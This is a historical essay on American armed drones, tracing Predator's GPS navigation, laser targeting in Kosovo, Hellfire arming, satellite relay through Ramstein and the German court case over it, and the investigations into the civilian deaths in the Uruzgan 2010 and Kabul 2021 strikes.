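Predator combined an inertial navigation system with a GPS receiver that used the military's precise code, so its navigation error did not grow with distance. The Lightning Bug's typical error of 3 per cent would have put it 15 nautical miles off course over a 500-nautical-mile flight.

The US Air Force declared GPS fully operational in April 1995, with 24 satellites in service, three months before the first Predators went to Albania. Engineers had begun planning around GPS much earlier. In 1988 General Atomics displayed a cheap drone meant to crash into its target. Neal Blue, the company's co-owner, had the idea partly because of GPS. The company abandoned the project but later reused the drone's name, Predator.

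Until May 2000 the American government deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, which could put an ordinary receiver off by about 100 metres. Military receivers could remove the added error, so Predator gained nothing when President Clinton ended the practice. The change made civilian receivers roughly ten times more accurate, which later helped people who built drones from commercial parts.

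A reliable position allowed an autopilot to do much of the flying. Air Combat Command's *Operations* describes aircraft that follow waypoints using GPS. *DarkStar and its Friends*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes operators who checked the aircraft's progress on a computer and changed its course with a mouse and keyboard instead of a joystick. That description fit Global Hawk and DarkStar, two drones then in development, better than it fit Predator. Both were to land automatically with the help of a ground receiver at a known location, which would measure the error in the GPS signals and send the aircraft corrections. The expected accuracy was 1.1 metres within 20 nautical miles of the airfield. Predator's pilot still landed it by hand, using the nose camera.

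Satellite navigation also gave Predator a better response to a lost link. If the crew lost contact, the aircraft was to fly back to base automatically. As a last resort it could end its own flight, and it was programmed to avoid coming down in densely populated areas. The satellite link and direct radio were meant to back each other up, but direct radio had a limited range. Beyond that range the only backup was the slow UHF link, which the Air Force intended to replace with a radio for talking to air traffic controllers.

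Until 2001, when the link to a Predator failed, the crew lost their pictures and sometimes the aircraft. The Predator was unarmed in those years, so there was no danger of it attacking anything.

### The tank that pilots could not find

NATO began bombing Serbian forces on 24 March 1999 to stop their campaign in Kosovo. To protect aircrews from missiles, it kept most aircraft above 15,000 feet, where clouds often hid the ground. Predator could fly below the clouds without risking a crew, and it found targets such as tanks. Controllers at NATO's air operations centre in Vicenza, Italy, watched the targets on live video.

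The pilots who were supposed to attack those targets could not see the video. A controller had to describe over the radio the terrain and buildings around a tank, while a pilot nearly three miles up tried to recognise the same place from a different angle. General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, later recalled that there was "no way to get that information, other than verbally" to the attacking aircraft. Whittle points out that spotting the Predator did not help, because the pilot could not tell where its camera was pointing.

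Predator's GPS receiver gave the position of the aircraft, and the tank might be several kilometres away. Suppose the aircraft is 4,500 metres above the ground and the tank is 9 km away along the camera's line of sight. The camera then looks down at an angle of 30 degrees. If the recorded angle is wrong by one degree, the calculated position moves along the ground by about

9,000 m × 0.0175 ÷ sin 30° ≈ 310 m

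An error in the assumed height of the ground also shifts the calculated position. If the computer assumes that the tank is 100 metres lower than it really is, as could easily happen in mountainous Kosovo, the position is wrong by another 170 metres. Predator's video could therefore show a tank clearly without providing coordinates accurate enough for a bomb.

In the first weeks of the war, NATO's controllers could see a tank and its pilots could strike it, but neither group could reliably tell the other where it was.

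Nine days into the war, the Air Force's chief of staff sent Colonel James Clark to Vicenza to look for a solution. One result was a second screen that showed controllers the Predator's position on a digital terrain map and the patch of ground its camera was filming. The patch appeared as a trapezoid because a camera looking down at an angle covers a wider strip at the far edge of its view than at the near edge. Controllers could now direct pilots to a place on a map, but the pilots still had to find the vehicle themselves.

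The other solution was a laser designator, which illuminates an object with an invisible laser beam. Sensors on another aircraft can detect the reflected light, and a laser-guided bomb can steer towards it. The operator marks the target directly, so nobody has to calculate its coordinates. On 14 April the Air Force ordered Big Safari, a specialist procurement office, to install one on Predator within three weeks.

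Big Safari borrowed a sensor turret that the Navy was buying for its helicopters. It had a laser and an infrared camera, but no daylight camera. On 4 May, a day before the deadline, a Predator over a Nevada test range pointed the laser at a target, and an A-10 attack aircraft detected the spot in the right place. The Predator's front landing gear then collapsed on landing and damaged the turret, which delayed the team by eight days. In the next test, on 12 May, F-15E fighters dropped four bombs at targets that a Predator had marked. Three hit, and the fourth malfunctioned.

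Two modified Predators reached Tuzla in Bosnia on 23 May, but mechanical problems kept them out of operations for ten more days. On 2 June the sensor operator, Jeff Guay, followed a Serbian military vehicle with the infrared camera until its crew hid it in a garage or barn. He pointed the laser at the building, and an A-10 dropped a 500-pound bomb. Serbia accepted peace terms the next day.

This single attack came seven weeks after the order and shows only that the method could work in combat. It depended on two people with different information. Guay had followed the vehicle and knew why the building was a target, while the A-10 pilot had a laser spot to aim at and had to trust that Guay had marked the right place. The laser could show the pilot which building Guay meant, but the infrared camera could not show Guay who else was under the roof.

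After the war, Air Combat Command removed the lasers and put the standard cameras back, because lasers were not in Predator's official requirements. Jumper took over the command in February 2000 and was furious when he found out. By then he was already thinking about giving Predator its own missiles, so that its crew would not need another aircraft to strike the targets it found.

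## Striking from another continent: the armed Predator and Reaper

In the Balkans, the Predator's crew worked in the same region as the aircraft. When the Americans flew it over Afghanistan, the crew was more than 3,000 miles away, and a year later about twice as far.

After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in August 1998, President Clinton pressed his officials to find a way to capture or kill its leader, Osama bin Laden. In September 2000 a small team began launching unarmed Predators from an airfield in Uzbekistan. Once an aircraft was on its way, a second crew flew it by satellite from a trailer at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. A consultant to Big Safari had devised the arrangement and called it "split operations". According to The Intercept's *Germany is the Tell-Tale Heart of America's Drone War* (2015), the CIA and the Air Force chose Ramstein because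 it was secure and within reach of a satellite that also covered Afghanistan.

Bierbauer, Cooter and Marks, who took part in the project, count 15 missions that year. On an early flight over a compound near Kandahar, live video showed a man whom analysts believed to be bin Laden. The camera showed him again on 28 September, but the people watching had no weapon that could reach him in time. Whittle reports that no submarine was in position to launch cruise missiles.

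### Fitting the missile

General Jumper had already announced on 1 May 2000 that he would arm the Predator. He was reacting to Kosovo, and the National Security Archive stresses that the decision originally had nothing to do with the CIA. The hunt for bin Laden probably explains why Jumper's staff soon wanted the work done within four months.

The Air Force had no suitable weapon light enough for the Predator, and its two candidates, a small bomb and a small cruise missile, were years from production. The Army had more than 11,000 Hellfires, 98-pound anti-tank missiles that homed in on the reflection of a laser, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. Helicopters fired them from below 2,000 feet, so engineers had to adapt the software for launches from 15,000 feet. The spring that held the missile on its rail until launch had 600 pounds of resistance, and overcoming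 that might have torn off the wing, so the engineers weakened it to about 235 pounds.

The arms control question from the 1970s came up again. The 1987 INF treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,300 miles, and a State Department lawyer thought that an armed Predator would count as one. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, pointed out that a cruise missile has a warhead, whereas Predator had landing gear and was meant to return. While they waited for a decision, the engineers removed a Predator's wings and propped them on sawhorses, because they were not allowed to attach a missile to a complete aircraft. The Pentagon cleared the project in December 2000.

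On 16 February 2001 a Predator in flight hit a tank with an inert Hellfire, and five days later it fired a live one. In tests against a specially built adobe house, the missile punched through the wall and burrowed into the ground, and people inside would probably have survived unless they were very close to the explosion. The team began asking the Army whether it could make the missile scatter more fragments.

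### Why the crew left Germany

Arming the Predator with a missile made it legally difficult to control the aircraft from the trailer at Ramstein. The Intercept reports that a Defense Department lawyer advised that a crew in Germany could not fire the missile without telling the German government and getting its permission. The lawyer cited the status of forces agreement, which governs what American troops may do in Germany. Officials feared that Berlin would refuse or that the plan would leak. They considered putting the crew on a ship or in another European country, then decided on the United States.

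Big Safari's consultant worked out how to do this, although other experts insisted it would fail. The satellite received the aircraft's signal on one antenna and sent it down through another to a ground station in Europe, and a fibre-optic cable then carried it across the Atlantic. In this method, which became known as *remote split operations*, a local crew launches and lands the aircraft while a crew on another continent flies the mission.

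| Arrangement | Aircraft took off from | Mission crew | Connection | Crew to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balkans, from 1995 | Albania, then Hungary | At the same airfield | Direct radio or one satellite link | Up to 500 miles |
| Afghanistan, 2000, unarmed | Uzbekistan | Ramstein, Germany | One satellite link | More than 3,000 miles |
| Afghanistan, from September 2001, armed | Uzbekistan at first | Langley, Virginia; later Nevada and other states | Satellite to Europe, then cable | More than 6,000 miles |

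The move changed where a person pressed the trigger, but the command and the video still passed through Germany, which is why German judges were considering the arrangement more than twenty years later.

### The first strike

On 4 September 2001, senior officials still disagreed over whether the CIA could legally use the weapon. After al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington a week later, the Air Force team assembled at CIA headquarters in Langley. It worked from a mobile home with a control station parked beside it, and made its first flight over Afghanistan on 17 September.

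On 7 October, the first night of the war, the crew followed the Taliban's leader, Mullah Mohammed Omar, and some of his followers from his house in Kandahar to a group of buildings in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, the Army officer commanding the war, ordered the crew to fire. The Hellfire destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, but Omar survived.

An Air Force crew was therefore flying a CIA mission on an Army general's order. Franks, who commanded the entire war, could decide whether to fire a single missile because headquarters now had live video. The White House Situation Room also received Predator video from the start of the war, and President Bush was one of its keenest viewers. According to Whittle, the dead men were only "assumed to be" Omar's bodyguards. Hours of clear video had shown where a group of people went, but not who was standing next to the vehicle.

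Bierbauer and his colleagues count more than 50 Hellfire launches in 2001 and 2002. In May 2002, a detachment of a squadron based at Indian Springs, Nevada, took over from the original unit. The Air Force later renamed the base Creech. It also bought the Reaper, a larger aircraft that carries bombs as well as Hellfires.

### From Nevada to the aircraft and back

Suppose a pilot at Creech turns an aircraft over Yemen. A computer in the control station converts the stick's movement into data, which travels by cable across the United States and under the Atlantic to Ramstein. A dish there transmits the data to a satellite, which relays it to the dish in the aircraft's nose, and the flight computer moves the control surfaces. The camera's video returns along the same path, and also goes from Ramstein to intelligence and military sites elsewhere.

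Brandon Bryant, a former camera operator, described Ramstein as something like a telephone exchange with a help desk. According to Airwars, crews called the base before and after every mission to connect to the relay, and whenever the signal weakened.

A relay in Europe is necessary because no single satellite can reach both Nevada and Afghanistan. The Earth's curvature limits a geostationary satellite's coverage to about 81 degrees of arc in each direction from the point below it, and the two places are some 180 degrees of longitude apart. A second satellite could connect them, but it would add another quarter of a second each way. Light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000 km a second, so it covers the 9,000 km from Nevada to Ramstein in about 0.05 seconds, or slightly more because cables do not run straight. Compared with a second satellite, the cable therefore saves roughly 0.4 seconds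 on a message and its reply.

The signal takes about 0.3 seconds to travel in each direction, nearly all of it on the satellite leg, and processing accounts for the rest of the delay. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* reports that data takes about a second to reach a drone over Yemen from the United States, which is at the upper end of Thirtyacre's range.

### Hitting a moving car

Take a total delay of 1.5 seconds, half of it for the picture to reach the crew and half for their command to reach the aircraft. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second, so it moves

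13.9 m/s × 1.5 s ≈ 21 m

between the moment the camera films it and the moment the aircraft acts on a command that the crew sent instantly. A weapon aimed at the spot where the crew saw the car would miss it by that distance, and by much more once the weapon's own flight is included. If a missile takes 25 seconds to arrive, the car travels nearly 350 metres in that time.

Laser guidance removes most of this error. The laser and the camera sit in the same turret and point the same way. The camera operator turns the turret at the rate that keeps the car under the crosshairs. If the car stays there in the picture, the laser is staying on it too, even though the picture is delayed. The missile steers towards the reflected light, correcting its course many times a second without commands from Nevada. Tracking software in the turret can also follow the car without waiting for the operator.

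The delay matters when the car does something unexpected. If the driver brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, a laser spot that keeps moving at the car's old speed will be ½ × 7 × 1.5² ≈ 8 metres ahead of the car when the correction arrives, even if the operator reacts instantly. If the operator takes another second to react, the gap grows to about 20 metres. Turning a corner has a similar effect.

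Because the missile follows the laser, the crew can also divert it after launch by pointing the laser at empty ground. But with a delay of 1.5 seconds and three seconds to notice and decide, they cannot respond to a person who comes into view in the last four or five seconds before impact, and the missile also needs time to turn. If the link failed while the missile was in flight, they could not divert it at all. A failure before launch is less dangerous, because the aircraft cannot fire without a command.

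Landing needs quick corrections that a missile's guidance system cannot supply. During a 1.5-second delay, an aircraft flying at 70 knots covers 54 metres. If its nose drops half a second before touchdown, it is on the ground before the pilot sees the drop. The local crew avoided this delay by using direct radio. These pilots had to live near the war, but a few of them could launch aircraft for many crews in the United States.

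### Paying for the sky

Each aircraft in flight needs a share of a satellite's capacity, mostly for its video. The Predator could use only Ku-band, and the American military had no Ku-band satellites, so it had to rent capacity from commercial operators. In early 2009, when the Obama administration was expanding drone operations in Yemen and Somalia, the Pentagon found a gap in its satellite coverage. Intelsat, a commercial operator, moved its Galaxy-26 satellite from above the United States to above the Indian Ocean to fill the gap.

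The Air Force measures its drone operations in combat air patrols, each of which keeps an aircraft over an area continuously. In 2010 Air Combat Command planned to increase the number of patrols from 45 to 65. Baghal (2016), in *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR*, explains that planners had to reserve satellite capacity for 98, because an aircraft flying out to relieve another needs its own link. That is one and a half times the planned number, so the planners presumably expected each patrol to have two aircraft in the air about half the time.

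Better cameras made the problem worse. The number of patrols was to rise by 44 per cent, and the bandwidth they needed by almost 300 per cent. A 2009 study had predicted that demand from drones would exceed commercial Ku-band capacity by 2018. Leasing more capacity was also slow. In 2003 the military's official process took 79 days on average, and planners could not tell whether a satellite had room until they tried to lease it. The Air Force planned to let Reapers use military Ka-band satellites as well, but in 2016 there were only seven, and many other users wanted them.

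Commanders always wanted more patrols than they had. Baghal quotes an Air Force general as saying that 11 patrols had met a third of their needs in Iraq in 2005–2007, while 65 later met only 21 per cent. Taken literally, these figures mean that demand rose from about 33 patrols to 310. Commanders lose little by asking for more, however, and Baghal also cites a congressional committee that accused the Pentagon of failing to set priorities.

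Satellite capacity limited the number of patrols, as did the supply of aircraft and crews. If the Air Force cannot rent enough capacity, it must fly fewer patrols or send poorer pictures. Poorer pictures weaken human control because the crew has to decide with less information. CorpWatch reports that the Reaper's camera used 3 to 10 megabits a second, and that an analyst would need 45 to tell whether someone is holding an object the size of a rifle. The 45-megabit figure cannot be right for every height and zoom setting, so it is at best a rough guide, but it suggests that crews often worked with pictures too coarse for the judgements they had to make.

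### More people in the decision

In Kosovo the attacking pilots could not see Predator's video. Big Safari began to solve this in November 2001 by fitting an AC-130 gunship, a heavily armed transport aircraft, with a C-band receiver, a decoder and two screens from a local shop. Predator could send video by direct radio to anyone nearby while its crew controlled it by satellite. The gunship's crew could study a target from up to 100 miles away and prepare their aim before anyone on the ground heard their engines.

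A month later Christopher Manuel, an Army Special Forces soldier, went to Big Safari's office in Ohio and asked for the same thing for troops on the ground. He took the first portable receiver, ROVER, to Afghanistan in February 2002. During one raid he saw on its screen that people running from a building were women and children, and he stopped other soldiers from shooting at them.

Manuel's case is the best argument for sharing the video, because he was close to the events and knew what his unit was about to do. People at headquarters could watch the same video and had the authority to order or forbid a strike, but they knew less about the place. With so many viewers, a decision to fire came to involve a pilot, a camera operator, analysts, troops on the ground and sometimes a general. Any of them might notice what the others had missed, but might also assume that someone else had checked.

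Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan intercepted the Predator's video with a $26 program. They could do this because the Air Force had left the video unencrypted to avoid slowing the link. The video showed them what the crew was looking at but did not let them control the aircraft.

### The dispute over Ramstein

In May 2013 the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster ARD reported that Ramstein's satellite station connected American pilots with drones over Africa. DW's *German link in drone attacks* describes one of their sources, an American military plan for a permanent station to replace a temporary one.

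Neither government addressed the point directly. President Obama said in Berlin that the United States did not use Germany "as a launching point" for drones, which the journalists had not alleged. The Pentagon said that the operations centre at Ramstein did not fly or control any aircraft. The German government told parliament that it had no information about the installation of the satellite system. However, American forces had told the German defence ministry about the planned station in April 2010 and November 2011, and the ministry had replied that it had no objections. These dates appear in Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a summary of the later court case for law students.

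The American Air Force was more candid in its 2010 budget request for the station, quoted by The Intercept, where it stated that without Ramstein drone "weapon strikes cannot be supported". Agencies tend to exaggerate in budget requests, and Bryant thought that the Air Force could have used another base in reach of the same satellites or sent more crews abroad. Ramstein was probably essential to the arrangement as it stood, but replaceable with time and money.

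The court case arose from a strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamer on 29 August 2012, which killed a Muslim cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaeda. The cleric's family said he was known for preaching against al-Qaeda. In October 2014 relatives sued the German government in Cologne. They argued that American drones could not fly over Yemen without Ramstein, and that Germany's constitution obliged it to protect their lives by preventing such use of the base.

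The Cologne court dismissed the claim in 2015. In March 2019 a higher court in Münster partly reversed the decision and ordered the government to ensure that American strikes through Ramstein complied with international law, as GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) recounts. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in November 2020. Two of the relatives then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, Germany's highest, which ruled against them on 15 July 2025.

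The constitutional judges nevertheless accepted much of the relatives' argument. They held that Germany has a general duty to uphold fundamental human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even for foreigners abroad. Individuals can rely on it in court if two conditions are met:

- German authorities must have made a specific contribution of some weight to the danger.
- There must be a serious risk that the other state will *systematically* break rules that protect life.

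The court found that a station built for these operations with the government's knowledge appeared to be a sufficient contribution to make Germany responsible. It noted that the relay stood on German territory, where German authorities could act. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, read this as settling the point in the relatives' favour, though the court's wording is cautious.

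The complaint failed because the court did not find a sufficient risk of systematic violations. The United States considers members of an armed group lawful targets even when they are not fighting, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would in principle allow them to be targeted only if they take a direct part in hostilities. The court considered the American position defensible, and said it must give great weight to the German government's legal view as long as that view is also defensible. A future claimant would therefore have to show that the American position is so weak that the German government could not reasonably accept it. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the judges for recognising a duty but leaving the government's reading of international law largely unchecked.

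The German court did not settle whether the attack on Khashamer was lawful, because its test concerned systematic violations. It also left open whether the government would have done enough, had the duty applied, by obtaining American assurances and raising the matter with American officials. Reuters' *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein* (2025) summarised the ruling more broadly, as a finding that Berlin was not violating international law. In February 2026 the court relied on the same principles when it declined to hear a complaint about German arms exports to Israel.

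### Flying the Reaper without the old relay

ECCHR, the human rights group that supported the relatives, said in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that Ramstein's central role in American drone operations was still undisputed in July 2025. Two newer techniques could change the arrangement.

Landing by satellite, which the Marine squadron described earlier has done with a Reaper, removes the need for pilots at the launch airfield, though mechanics still have to refuel, arm and repair the aircraft there. A Reaper could use a remote airstrip that has no control station, and a crew in the United States could divert it to another airstrip if the first came under attack. But without a local crew, direct radio is no longer available as a second way to land the aircraft.

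The other technique is to control the aircraft through satellites in low orbit. General Atomics (2023) reports that it flew a Reaper this way with the Air National Guard on 22 December 2022, after several weeks of ground tests. The company, which makes the aircraft, says the link significantly reduces delay and works in every phase of flight. It would also work near the poles, where geostationary satellites are below the horizon.

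In the example of the car, the two trips through a geostationary satellite take about 0.5 of the 1.5 seconds. Low satellites would remove nearly all of that half second, but the processing time would remain unless engineers shortened it as well, and the car would still move about 15 metres in that time. Low satellites that pass messages to one another could also carry a command from Nevada to Yemen without a station in Germany, which could matter more than the gain in speed.

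## Uruzgan 2010: a working link and a mistaken attack

On 21 February 2010 American helicopters destroyed three vehicles full of civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. A Predator crew at Creech had been following the vehicles over a satellite link for more than three hours. The Army's investigators did not list the link among the causes of the mistaken attack. The video arrived and the radio worked. Analysts in Florida first reported a child three hours before the helicopters fired.

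Holder, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations*, calls the Uruzgan attack the only American drone operation whose details are public. The Army conducted 57 interviews, and in 2011 it released more than 2,000 pages after a legal challenge by the American Civil Liberties Union. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011), in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*, published the official record of what the Predator crew said and heard. The geographer Derek Gregory notes in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, on his site Geographical Imaginations, that the file contains no video from the Predator, no interviews with its camera operators, and only scattered quotations from the analysts' text messages.

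### Who could see and who could decide

At about 3 a.m. a dozen American Special Forces soldiers and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a suspected explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. At about 5 a.m. the crew of an AC-130 gunship protecting the team saw two vehicles meet a few miles to the north. At 5:08 the drivers flashed their headlights. A third vehicle joined them later.

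The passengers included shopkeepers, students, people with medical appointments and families visiting relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority whom the Taliban had long persecuted, and they travelled together in the dark because they thought it safer. To the Americans, a group of vehicles moving before dawn looked like a military convoy.

The Army captain who led the team, known as the ground force commander, could order an air strike if he had positively identified the people as armed and an imminent threat. At 5:14 his team told the AC-130 crew that he intended "to destroy the vehicles and the personnel", according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed version of David Cloud's reconstruction for the *Los Angeles Times*. He could not see the vehicles, and when the AC-130 ran short of fuel and left at 5:34, he had to rely on what the Predator crew told him.

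Information reached the commander in several steps. Video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the Predator's pictures and typed their observations into a chat room. The crew's intelligence coordinator in Nevada read the messages aloud, and the pilot decided what to pass on by radio to an air controller, who was on the ground with the commander. The screeners could not speak to the controller or hear what the pilot told him. The helicopter crews who fired could not see the video either. The attacking pilots in Kosovo had also lacked the video, but the people watching it there knew they were looking at a tank.

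### What happened to the reports of children

Gregory's third instalment, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, follows the messages minute by minute.

| Time | What the screeners wrote | What the pilot told the air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | At least one child, then two children, near an SUV | "Two possible children" and a possible rifle |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | "Potential use of human shields" |
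| 7:10 | The vehicles seem to be leaving, and are too far away to be flanking the troops | Nothing of this assessment |
| About 7:38 | 21 military-age males, no females, two possible children | The same, and "early teens" when the controller asked about age |
| Soon afterwards | One adolescent | One adolescent |

The word "possible" in the first row came from the pilot. He had just complained to his crew that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report a rifle, and the camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot later told investigators that he added "possible" whenever the crew was unsure of a screener's report. The remark about human shields followed what the crew took for a scuffle at the pickup truck, and they did not ask the screeners about it. Gregory thinks it is impossible to know whether the crew was reinterpreting the message about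 the child.

Two hours later, "children" changed to "early teens" when the controller asked whether the pilot meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed an age of about 12, and the pilot answered without consulting the screeners. The screeners then agreed and reduced their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". He later told investigators that a military-age male could be as young as 13, so the one child still reported was close to being counted as a potential fighter.

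At 7:40 the controller said the commander had made his positive identification, based on the weapons, the ages and sexes of the passengers, and the intercepted messages. The crew and the screeners thought they had seen three rifles, but nobody found any weapons after the attack.

The screeners were more careful than the crew, but they were also wrong. They reported no females, although several women were in the vehicles, and they finally reported one adolescent, although as many as four of the children were under six. The Predator was filming from about 14,000 feet, and a military lawyer who saw the video in Kandahar called its resolution "fairly poor". He sensibly concluded that anyone recognisable as a child in it must be quite young.

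Another message, by contrast, became more urgent as it was passed on. At about 5:45 the commander asked for aircraft as a precaution, using an informal category that Special Forces had invented for troops who expected a fight. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become a report that troops were already fighting. Their lieutenant radioed that they were responding to trucks "with heavy weapons" and 35 to 50 Taliban, although no one had seen a heavy weapon.

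### The vehicles turn away

Just before 7 a.m. two F-15E fighters flew over, although the commander had asked for helicopters. The vehicles, which had been heading south towards Khod, turned west. The commander believed that the noise had alerted the occupants. The Predator crew discussed whether the vehicles were fleeing or *flanking* (going around the troops to attack from the side). At 7:08 the pilot told the controller that he could not tell, which was a fair assessment. Two minutes later the screeners said they thought the vehicles were too far away to be flanking, but the pilot did not pass this on. He told investigators that he had made the most "conservative" call, meaning the one that best protected American troops.

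The vehicles were about 5.5 km from the troops when the Americans first saw them. Estimates of the distance at the time of the attack range from 12.8 km, which a sergeant in Kandahar measured in a straight line shortly beforehand, to Holder's 21 km. The estimates may differ partly because some were measured by road or from different starting points, but by every estimate the vehicles had moved away.

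Distance mattered because the commander needed an imminent threat to justify a strike. He thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. They would have had to average 38 to 51 km/h to cover the 12.8 km in that time, even on a straight road. For most of the morning they had rarely exceeded 16 km/h, and at that speed the journey would take 48 minutes. They had sped up for a while after 7 a.m., but one helicopter pilot still estimated three hours. The commander was also getting reports of more intercepted calls to gather, families leaving nearby villages, and gunfire to the south, which made an enemy attack seem close. He concluded that the enemy was surrounding him.

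### The command posts

The Predator's video played on a giant screen at Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar. The captain on duty overnight had been in the job for three weeks, and the senior officers were asleep. He made no entries in the mission log for two hours after 5:36, and he did not wake anyone.

After the shift changed, a more experienced captain fetched the lawyer, Brad Cowan. Cowan saw no hostile act or intent in the video, so he advised against an air strike and recommended a show of force instead. Another unit offered Apache helicopters that could stop the vehicles and search them, and the officers in Kandahar accepted, but nobody told the ground force commander.

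Meanwhile Colonel Gus Benton, their superior at Bagram, had telephoned to urge a strike. He believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod. An investigator later pointed out that an icon on the video showed them heading southwest, and Benton said he had missed it.

The staff in Kandahar could not easily call the commander, because his team probably kept its satellite radio switched off to save the battery. The quickest way to stop the attack was to type a message to the Predator crew in Nevada, who had been describing a target all morning. The crew's pilot would then have radioed the controller and asked the commander to turn on his satellite phone. The commander insisted that he reported his decision to Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30, but the investigators could not check this because the surviving transcripts of his reports end at 6:50. The day captain said that his headquarters would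 have stopped the attack if it had known.

### The attack and the count of the dead

According to Holder, two Kiowa helicopters attacked with missiles and rockets at 8:46. Their crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were present. The Predator did not fire, though its crew was preparing to use its one remaining missile on anyone who ran. The survivors stayed near the vehicles and surrendered. Someone on the Predator's radio or intercom mentioned women within six minutes of the strike, and children within 25 minutes.

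Early news reports put the death toll at 27 or as high as 33. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the passengers' villages counted 23, including boys aged three and four. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives "up to 23" killed and 12 injured. According to Gregory, the Army compensated the families of 23 dead. The elders' figure is the most credible, since the Army is unlikely to have compensated families for deaths it did not believe had happened.

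### Findings and penalties

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, ordered the investigation within hours of learning that the dead were civilians. Major General Timothy McHale found four causes: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the commander's decision to attack, and poorly defined terms.

McHale criticized the crew most harshly. He wrote that they "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force, and that their reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional". According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), he also found that the crew led the commander to believe that the vehicles contained only armed insurgents. This is slightly overstated, because the pilot did mention two possible children and later an adolescent,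 and the commander decided to attack anyway.

McHale found that the command posts had failed to give the commander an analysis of the evidence and had waited 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties. He recommended that the military stop using the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility. McChrystal agreed, over the objections of senior Special Forces officers.

McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade commanders, and gave two junior officers a milder letter of admonishment. A reprimand usually ends an officer's career. Nobody faced a court-martial. McHale's Army investigation could not discipline the Air Force crew, so McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. Brigadier General Robert Otto, who did so, concluded that McHale had overstated the crew's role relative to the other causes.

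The crew's squadron commander had made a similar argument to McHale, saying that the air controller was already "leaning extremely far forward" when the Predator arrived. The message at 5:14 supports him, because the ground force commander had announced his intention before the crew had reported much. But one of McHale's investigators found 13 passages in which the crew altered the screeners' assessments. Gregory thinks both sides had a point, because others began treating the vehicles as a threat and the crew strengthened that belief.

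Holder warns against relying too heavily on the transcript, which follows the crew's conversation and leaves out most of the other participants. In one exchange the camera operator says "Killchain!" to the intelligence coordinator. A colleague explained that crews typed the phrase to keep irrelevant messages out of the chat room, but a reader could mistake it for an eager call to attack. The crew's coarse jokes need no such explanation, but many other people had more power than the crew over what happened to the vehicles.

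### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Eleven years later, an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla outside a family home in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. Five of the children were seven or younger, according to CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Three days earlier a bombing at Kabul's airport had killed more than 180 people, including 13 American troops, and the military expected another attack. It watched Ahmadi from the air for eight hours. The Intercept (2021) reports that one of the actions that seemed suspicious was picking up a laptop bag. The Pentagon first announced that it had killed a member of the local branch of Islamic State. Nearly three weeks later it admitted that all the dead were civilians.

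Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. The same description would fit Uruzgan, where people also feared an attack before they saw the vehicles and then found hours of ordinary behaviour suspicious.

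In Uruzgan the screeners reported children early and the crew weakened the reports, whereas in Kabul, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021), the people watching failed to notice a child just before the strike. According to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, Said recommended better checks for children and having someone in the strike team argue for innocent explanations. The screeners and the lawyer in Uruzgan had already argued against the common view, so his second proposal would help only if the objection reached the person who decides.

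The military also handled the aftermath differently. Six officers received letters over Uruzgan, but the military held no one accountable for Kabul, a decision that Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised. The Air Force classified Said's full report. The *New York Times* later sued and obtained 66 redacted pages of a separate Central Command investigation, much less than the public has about Uruzgan.

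### Does distance weaken judgement?

Critics of remote warfare often cite the Uruzgan transcript. They argue that people who kill through a screen become detached from their victims, and that hours of video make them believe they understand a place they have never visited. The transcript supports both claims. The camera operator called the vehicles a "sweet target", and after the attack the crew joked about survivors giving first aid. When the passengers stopped for dawn prayers, the camera operator took this as a sign that they were Taliban, though most devout Muslims in Afghanistan would also have stopped to pray.

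Defenders reply that a remote crew can watch for hours without fearing for its life, while commanders, lawyers and analysts check its work. The commander of the air wing at Creech said of his crews, "We own time." James Gonzalez, a former camera operator, told Coffee or Die after the Kabul strike that "multiple eyes" had watched every attack he took part in.

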